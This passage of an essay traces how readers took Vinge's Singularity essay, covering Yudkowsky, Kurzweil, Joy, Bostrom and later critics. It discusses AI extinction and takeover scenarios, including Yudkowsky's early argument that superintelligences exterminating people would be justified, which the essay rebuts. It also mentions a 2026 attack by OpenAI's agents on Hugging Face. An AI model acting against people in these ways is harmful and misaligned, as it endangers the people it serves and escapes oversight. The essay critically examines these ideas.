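Transcendence is harder to foresee than extinction because so much of its value depends on what it would be like to live through. People can know that death would be bad for them without understanding what would kill them. To know that life as a superhuman would be good for them, they would need some idea of how it would feel and what they would care about by then, which Bostrom conceded people might be unable to imagine.

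Michael Lorrey argued on a mailing list that the Singularity is always in the future, because people who become more intelligent can see further ahead. In a reply collected with the posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it as more of a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person is traveling the whole way. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but he did not think it natural to say that the embryo had simply moved on to better things.

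If the change is that large, a superhuman's report that life is wonderful may not help an ordinary person decide whether to become superhuman, because the superhuman may be judging by values the ordinary person doesn't share. Reports about small changes are more useful. Someone deciding whether to improve her memory could ask people who had already done so, and they would still be enough like her for their answers to help.

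## How readers took the essay: promise, warning or religion

Vinge's essay is best known for the two sentences that open its abstract, which predict superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era. Damien Broderick opened his 1998 commentary with them, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses them as its motto. Both quotations stop just before Vinge asks whether events can be guided "so that we may survive". Without that question, the prediction fits almost any reader's views, because it leaves open whether the end of the human era would be a disaster or an advance.

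*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that accounts of the singularity disagree even about whether the superintelligence would be a machine or "(post-) human". Vinge left that open, so readers could supply their own ending. The paper also credits him and I. J. Good with expecting machines to design ever better machines, but this is only one of Vinge's four routes to superintelligence. Readers who know only that route will find it hard to see why he had any hope.

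### The promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky was still a teenager when he took up the hopeful half of Vinge's essay. He traced his interest to Vinge's novella *True Names*, and said that when he read it he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996, he argued that there was a moral reason to hurry, because about 150,000 people die every day and superhuman minds could stop those deaths. On this view any delay is a catastrophe, since some 55 million people die each year.

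His 1998 commentary on Vinge is stranger. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and admitted he didn't know whether it would "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms". He still thought it was a good thing, for roughly these reasons:

1. Questions about what is good have true answers, which don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. More intelligent minds are better at finding true answers.
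3. They are also more likely to act on what they find, and better able to.
4. So the best way to bring about the good, whatever it turns out to be, is to create more intelligent minds.

If such minds exterminated people, he added, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims would agree, were they as intelligent.

The third step is the weak one. A burglar can know that burglary is wrong and still steal, and greater intelligence may only make him more skilled at it. Yudkowsky saw part of the problem, allowing that morality might instead depend on the observer, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong". A more frightened reader would have wanted to give the machine goals chosen by people, such as serving humans. But Yudkowsky called it a hideously bad idea to build a machine with such arbitrarily chosen goals, because it might come to interpret the words differently.

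Yudkowsky also considered the Singularity nearly inevitable. He thought a civilization could avoid it only by dying out first, though perhaps one in a thousand could delay it for a long time.

Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with all this and wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but that the feeling was a reason to be careful. He noticed how much power came from claiming that something is both good and bound to happen. Many of the most successful ideologies had combined the two, he wrote, "independent of the truth of the underlying claims".

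He didn't explain why the pair works so well, but each belief discourages people from questioning the other. People who believe that a change is inevitable have little reason to ask whether it is good, since asking won't stop it. If they also believe it is good, they have little reason to look for a way out, and anyone who opposes it seems both wicked and bound to fail.

Vinge said that sometimes both claims are true, and that people should compare events as they unfold with the scenarios they have imagined. He did not conclude that Yudkowsky was wrong. This answer was fair to Yudkowsky, and Vinge needed it because his own essay argues that the Singularity is unavoidable and then describes its "happiest dreams". In his reply to David Brin, he admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to "conclusions that fit some kind of inner needs". The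 1993 essay is not a pure case of the pairing, however, because it discusses extinction after arguing that the Singularity is unavoidable and before describing the happiest dreams.

Broderick wanted the promise for human beings. He was amazed at how many people denounced the idea of living indefinitely. They argued that life is sweet only because it ends, as food tastes best to the hungry. He had some sympathy with the point about hunger but thought it proved too little. He asked whether freedom needs a class of slaves to contrast with, and whether healthy people are happy only because somebody else is dying of cancer. He called asking what anyone would do with endless time "a compliant slave's self-defeating question", and his answer was "whatever you wish".

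Broderick could have added that hunger improves a meal the hungry person then eats, so the example supports having some hardship within a life but not ending that life. His opponents would need a different argument, perhaps that people take their choices seriously only when time is short.

In 1991, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist, or friend of the Singularity, who works to bring it about safely. This later meaning is a little awkward for anyone who thinks the Singularity is inevitable, since it would then happen without activists. But it fits Vinge's comparison with an avalanche, which leaves people limited freedom to influence what happens.

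Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the promise to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005). He expected the Singularity around 2045 and described a world that would be "still human" but would have gone beyond its biological roots. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, which Vinge had only wished for.

Kurzweil's confidence comes from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which Fisher and Severini describe. Any single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. But as one technology levels off another takes over, and Kurzweil thinks the successive curves, each steeper than the last, add up to steady exponential growth. He extends the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence saturates the universe, and he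 has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

This partly answers Vinge's doubt about whether hardware would keep improving. Under Kurzweil's law, a plateau in one kind of hardware hardly matters, because another kind will replace it. But past replacements don't guarantee the next one, since the record would look just as good right before the first failure.

Kurzweil also has a theory of the self that makes merging with machines sound safe. He believes that a person is basically a pattern, which can persist while the matter that carries it changes. If so, replacing brain cells with electronics need not kill anyone. The theory is much less help with Vinge's problem of a mind that never stops growing. If anything, it gives people more reason to worry, because such growth would change the pattern.

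He also devoted a chapter of the book to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A website that collects his writings reprints text from Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*, the heading of the essay's excited opening part.

### The warning

That chapter was largely a reply to Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy talked with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, and what he heard and later read alarmed him. This led him to write "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000.

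People often mention Joy and Vinge together, but Joy's picture of intelligent machines comes from Kurzweil and Moravec, and little if anything in his article comes directly from Vinge's essay. Still, the two pieces do resemble each other. Joy reproduces a passage about an elite that no longer needs anyone's work and might decide to exterminate the masses. He found it in Kurzweil, and it turned out to be by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. The passage seriously makes the same point that Drexler made jokingly in his remark about governments and citizens.

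Joy worried most about things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, tiny machine or robot that can reproduce may spread from a single mistake, and a small group could make one without a government's resources. Vinge's essay has almost nothing on this. Joy also rejected the hope of transcendence at the end of the essay. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and wrote that "our humanity may well be lost".

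He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and even give up some of the knowledge behind them. His article's best example against Vinge's argument from competition is the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international treaty followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. The example shows that a great power can stop unilaterally, contrary to Vinge, but also that its rival may carry on, much as Vinge would have predicted.

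Yudkowsky changed his mind more dramatically. By 2001 he was writing about how to make AI friendly to people, and in autobiographical posts in 2008 he described his earlier view as a serious mistake. He had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. He gave up this third step when he came to believe that a mind's goals depend on how it is built, so that a very intelligent machine might pursue almost anything.

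Yudkowsky kept much of the rest of his earlier view. He still expected superhuman minds to remake the world quickly, and his later warnings repeat the 1998 point about spare atoms. With one premise changed, this view became the argument he and Nate Soares published in 2025 that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. He also dropped the other half of the pairing that had worried Vinge, the belief that superhuman AI was bound to come. He and Soares want governments to stop the race to build it, which would be pointless if it were inevitable.

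Nick Bostrom's contribution was to sort the outcomes. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, divides the possible long-term futures into four families:

- Extinction: humanity dies out.
- Recurrent collapse: civilization falls and recovers, over and over.
- Plateau: humanity settles into a condition not very different from today's.
- Posthumanity: the basic conditions of human life change radically.

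Bostrom groups possible human futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Vinge's golden age without progress is a plateau. Recurrent collapse doesn't appear in the 1993 essay, although in 1998 Vinge imagined a more traditional society with "intermediate destruction" and fallen civilizations. Bostrom separates extinction from posthumanity, which Vinge had joined. He points out that a species can end by dying out or by turning into something else, and he counts only the first as extinction. People who gradually became their own successors would belong under posthumanity, even if no *Homo sapiens* remained.

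Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it meets any one of several criteria, which include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and a large share of people with cognitive abilities far beyond the current human maximum. None of the criteria requires that life be good. He also avoids calling growing technological power "progress" because the word implies that things are improving.

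Separating the families allowed clearer questions. The likelihood that everyone will die can be estimated, at least in principle, without first settling what counts as human, as an estimate for "the end of the human era" would require. People can also work together to prevent extinction without agreeing on anything else. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Far fewer would have signed if it had also taken a position on whether humans should merge with machines.

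The contrast between extinction and posthumanity leaves out Vinge's point that the best case resembles the worst. A trillion self-aware minds, each devoted to one dull task inside a larger mind, would pass Bostrom's population test if they counted as people, and so would a trillion happy immortals. The future that Vinge thought might be scarier than extinction therefore falls into the same category as his happiest dreams. Bostrom knew that posthuman futures could be dreadful, and his earlier paper on existential risks had a category for some of them. But a reader who remembers only the contrast will guard against extinction and may not look closely at posthuman futures.

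The boundary can also be hard to draw. If machines replaced everyone and carried on human culture, Moravec would say that humanity had turned into something else, and Joy would say that it had died out. They would agree about every physical fact but disagree about what counts as a continuation of humanity. Anyone applying Bostrom's families here would first have to settle that question.

Bostrom also loosened Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can. Under his Technological Completion Conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He doesn't insist that this is true, and he adds that people may not use a capability they have and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. So funding intelligence amplification first would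 not prevent machine superintelligence, but it might mean that better minds were around to deal with it. Vinge hoped for this kind of nudge, which is possible even if the Singularity can't be avoided.

### Both, or neither

David Brin, a novelist and friend of Vinge's, placed him in a long tradition. Brin wrote in 1998 that people have always dreamed of rising to a higher state, usually through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the last century some had instead put their faith in knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians thought a correct model of society or the mind would make people happier. Others had believed in eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies and, lately, encrypting every message on the Internet. Brin thought bright people who feel out of place are especially prone to such dreams and often despise the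 society around them.

He still said that he believed in the Singularity, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He argued that the means of mass destruction were spreading to smaller and smaller groups, so either wisdom would grow very quickly or everyone was doomed.

Taken by itself, this is a clear example of what he had just diagnosed, since the awfulness of the alternative is no evidence that it won't happen. His better argument was by elimination among three possible futures: a singularity, or at least a rise to some more knowledgeable society; self-destruction; and a retreat into a traditional society that forbids risky exploration. If the second and third are worse, a sensible person aims for the first even without being sure of reaching it.

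Vinge's reply undermines the argument by elimination, because he wrote that his version of the first future unfortunately didn't rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". If a singularity can kill everyone, aiming for it is no longer a way to avoid the second future. The choice then depends on how dangerous each path is, and a dull traditional society might be preferable. Vinge didn't much like that prospect either, and joked that ten thousand years of legacy software was almost as intimidating as anything else they were discussing.

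Brin also asked whether people could design their successors "to think of themselves as human". The idea is attractive to anyone who fears replacement, but a machine could sincerely call itself human and still treat people badly, as humans have often done.

Gregory Benford expected that "most of humanity won't take part" in the Singularity and that the bulk of people would "barely be aware" that others had gone on ahead. He gave one reason from physics and one from human nature.

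The reason from physics was that any singularity can be removed by "a simple resistive term", by which he meant that nothing works perfectly. An example shows what he had in mind. Suppose that some ability *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

The ability becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1. Subtracting a resistance of *x*³/1000, to stand for breakdowns and shortages that get worse as the system grows, changes the result. The ability rises quickly at first but levels off at 1,000, where growth and resistance balance. A simple resistive term may therefore prevent the runaway, but only if it grows faster than whatever drives the growth. With a resistance of only *x*/2, the ability still becomes infinite, at a time of about 1.4 instead of 1.

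Vinge readily agreed that nothing need become infinite. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the related objection that a technological singularity isn't a mathematical one and that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. This objection applies more to the word "singularity" than to Vinge's prediction, since a mind that leveled off at a thousand times human ability would still end the human era as he meant it.

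Benford's other reason was envy, which he called eternal. The few who pulled ahead would have to protect themselves against "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity". Unlike nearly everyone else who wrote about the essay, he asked what people might do to superhumans rather than the reverse.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that the dread and the hope were often reactions to the same fact. He wrote that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". His remedy was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing.

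This idea may well comfort someone facing a slow transformation, and it is close to Parfit's view of survival. But it can comfort people too easily, because a process can stop, and anyone who learns to see every drastic change as a continuation will be slow to notice when one is an end.

### Is it religion?

Several of Vinge's friendliest readers noticed how religious the subject sounded. Max More saw in it "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Broderick regretted that the expected dates for the singularity were so close to those the superstitious had proposed for the end of the world. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, saw no evidence for superhuman "Powers" with thoughts that people could never understand, and called belief in them nothing more than religious faith.

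Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the work of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil shares the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: people feel alienated in the present world, expect a new and heavenly one, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religious argument. One of them, Meghan O'Gieblyn, sees strong echoes of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in the movement, and possibly a direct historical link. Kurzweil hasn't always discouraged comparisons with religion. He answered "Not yet" when documentary makers asked him whether God exists.

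Vinge's 1993 essay contains plenty of religious language for these critics to cite. He writes of "transcendental events" and "benevolent gods", worries about the soul, and ends with a definition of God. When Peter McCluskey suggested in 1998 that "the transcendence" would be a better name than "the singularity", Vinge liked the suggestion but noted that the name's greatest weakness might be its association with religious transformations.

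Still, Geraci's pattern fits Vinge only in part. His essay has the new world and the transformed minds, but he shows little sign of being alienated from the present world and promises nobody a place in the next. Apocalypses usually end with the good rewarded and the wicked punished. In Vinge's story, everyone might die or a sinister elite might inherit everything, regardless of anyone's virtue. He also makes his prediction testable by giving dates and describing the signs people should expect to see if the Singularity is not going to happen. The religious reading suits Kurzweil's talk of destiny much better.

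Vinge himself told an interviewer, in a passage that Elon University collected, "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow." His view was that if people can make machines as intelligent as themselves, somebody will soon make machines that are more intelligent. "Narrow" is a fair description of that central claim, which a person could accept without hoping for anything, but it does not fit the last part of his essay.

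A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a prediction is false. Warnings about nuclear war also describe fire from the sky and the end of the world. But the resemblance does affect how much weight to give other people's belief. If many people would expect a great transformation whether or not one was coming, their expectation is very poor evidence for it. Their arguments still have to be examined one at a time. Broderick reached the same conclusion when he said that the subject needed "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue".

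An older forecast, by the historian Henry Adams, should trouble believers in the singularity more than any prophet's, because Adams extrapolated a measured trend, as Vinge did with computer hardware. Fisher and Severini describe how Adams studied the growth of coal production, found that it kept doubling, and in 1904 announced a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal production stopped following his curve long ago, and his prediction about thought has not come true. Vinge had a stronger case because he also described a mechanism, minds that can improve minds.

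### Readers since Vinge's death

Vinge died on 20 March 2024. The headline of his *Ars Technica* obituary called him the father of the tech singularity, which is generous because von Neumann had used the word earlier and Good had already described runaway machine intelligence. Brin's tribute is more informative about Vinge's attitude. Brin wrote that some people had accused Vinge of optimism because his stories so often showed people solving their problems, but that the stories went on to show the new problems those solutions created. He remembered Vinge often asking, "What if we succeed? Do you think that will be the end of it?"

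Vinge called himself a rampant optimist in the 1993 essay, and he was optimistic about what technology could do. He was much less sure that people would like the result, and most of the problems he describes in the last part of the essay arise only after everything has gone right.

Readers still use the essay selectively. In *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), Ridvan Bariiev of the University of Warsaw uses Vinge to support a theory of future war. He says that Vinge expected a Post-Human era marked "not by the end of humanity, but by the rise of superhumanity". Vinge did expect the rise of superhumanity, but Bariiev's summary omits that he also named physical extinction as a possibility and said that something else might be scarier.

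Bariiev makes three other mistakes:

- He dates the essay to 1983 in his text, though his own footnote gives 1993.
- He says that Asimov's Laws would become "indispensable ethical frameworks" after the Singularity. Vinge expected competitors to abandon any such rules that were strict enough to be safe.
- He presents intelligence amplification as Vinge's way to reduce the risk, in place of pure AI. Vinge couldn't say that it was safer, and he did not want AI research to lose funding.

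Bariiev's readings of Asimov's Laws and of amplification make Vinge's essay more reassuring than it is. He keeps Vinge's argument about competition and applies it to armies. He argues that no state can let its rivals get ahead, so even a general wish to slow down would achieve nothing. He concludes that NATO should support military research in Ukraine, where he thinks this new kind of warfare is already taking shape. Vinge had used such a military race as his example of how everyone might actually die.

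In October 2026 one writer quoted Vinge's line about extinction alongside that year's AI incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. The quotation is accurate and keeps Vinge's caution, presenting extinction only as a possible result of superhuman intelligence. But the writer describes the prediction as one about machines, which leaves out the possibility that humans might become superhuman.

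That month, in *Will AI kill us all* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman traced the extinction warning to Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni*. His notes correctly distinguish the column from the 1993 essay, but the passage he quotes doesn't support his claim. In it, Vinge predicts that people will create intelligences greater than their own and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". This is a claim about the limits of human knowledge and doesn't mention extinction. A well-known passage of the same column does mention nuclear war, but as something a novelist would need to put between now and the far future to avoid the Singularity and keep the story intelligible.

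Vinge later called the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity", and it is arguably where the idea began in his writing. He wrote the sentence about extinction ten years later. Karel Čapek had imagined machines wiping people out long before Vinge, in a 1920 play where robots kill all but one human being.

Klainerman traces the warning in order to reject it. He doubts that an AI system could keep improving itself without people, and compares the task to making a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, he says, but not a cell whose parts sustain one another. He points out that today's systems improve by pursuing objectives that people set, such as predicting the next word, and asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

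The comparison with the cell is a useful warning against inferring a runaway from a count of components. The question about calculus is less of a problem for Vinge than it seems, because natural selection favored only leaving descendants and still produced animals that discovered calculus. Klainerman accepts that optimizing for one thing can produce unexpected abilities, but only within limits that somebody has prescribed. He would have to explain why the human brain is not a counterexample.

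He then describes his own work with AI, which he calls a constant dialogue. He sets the goals and judges the results, and the machine checks calculations, tests examples and develops the approaches he suggests. He thinks all research should keep people in charge like this, and hopes it will free mathematicians for the work that needs imagination. Vinge had recommended much the same approach in the 1993 essay, in the part on intelligence amplification, and regarded it as another route to the Singularity.
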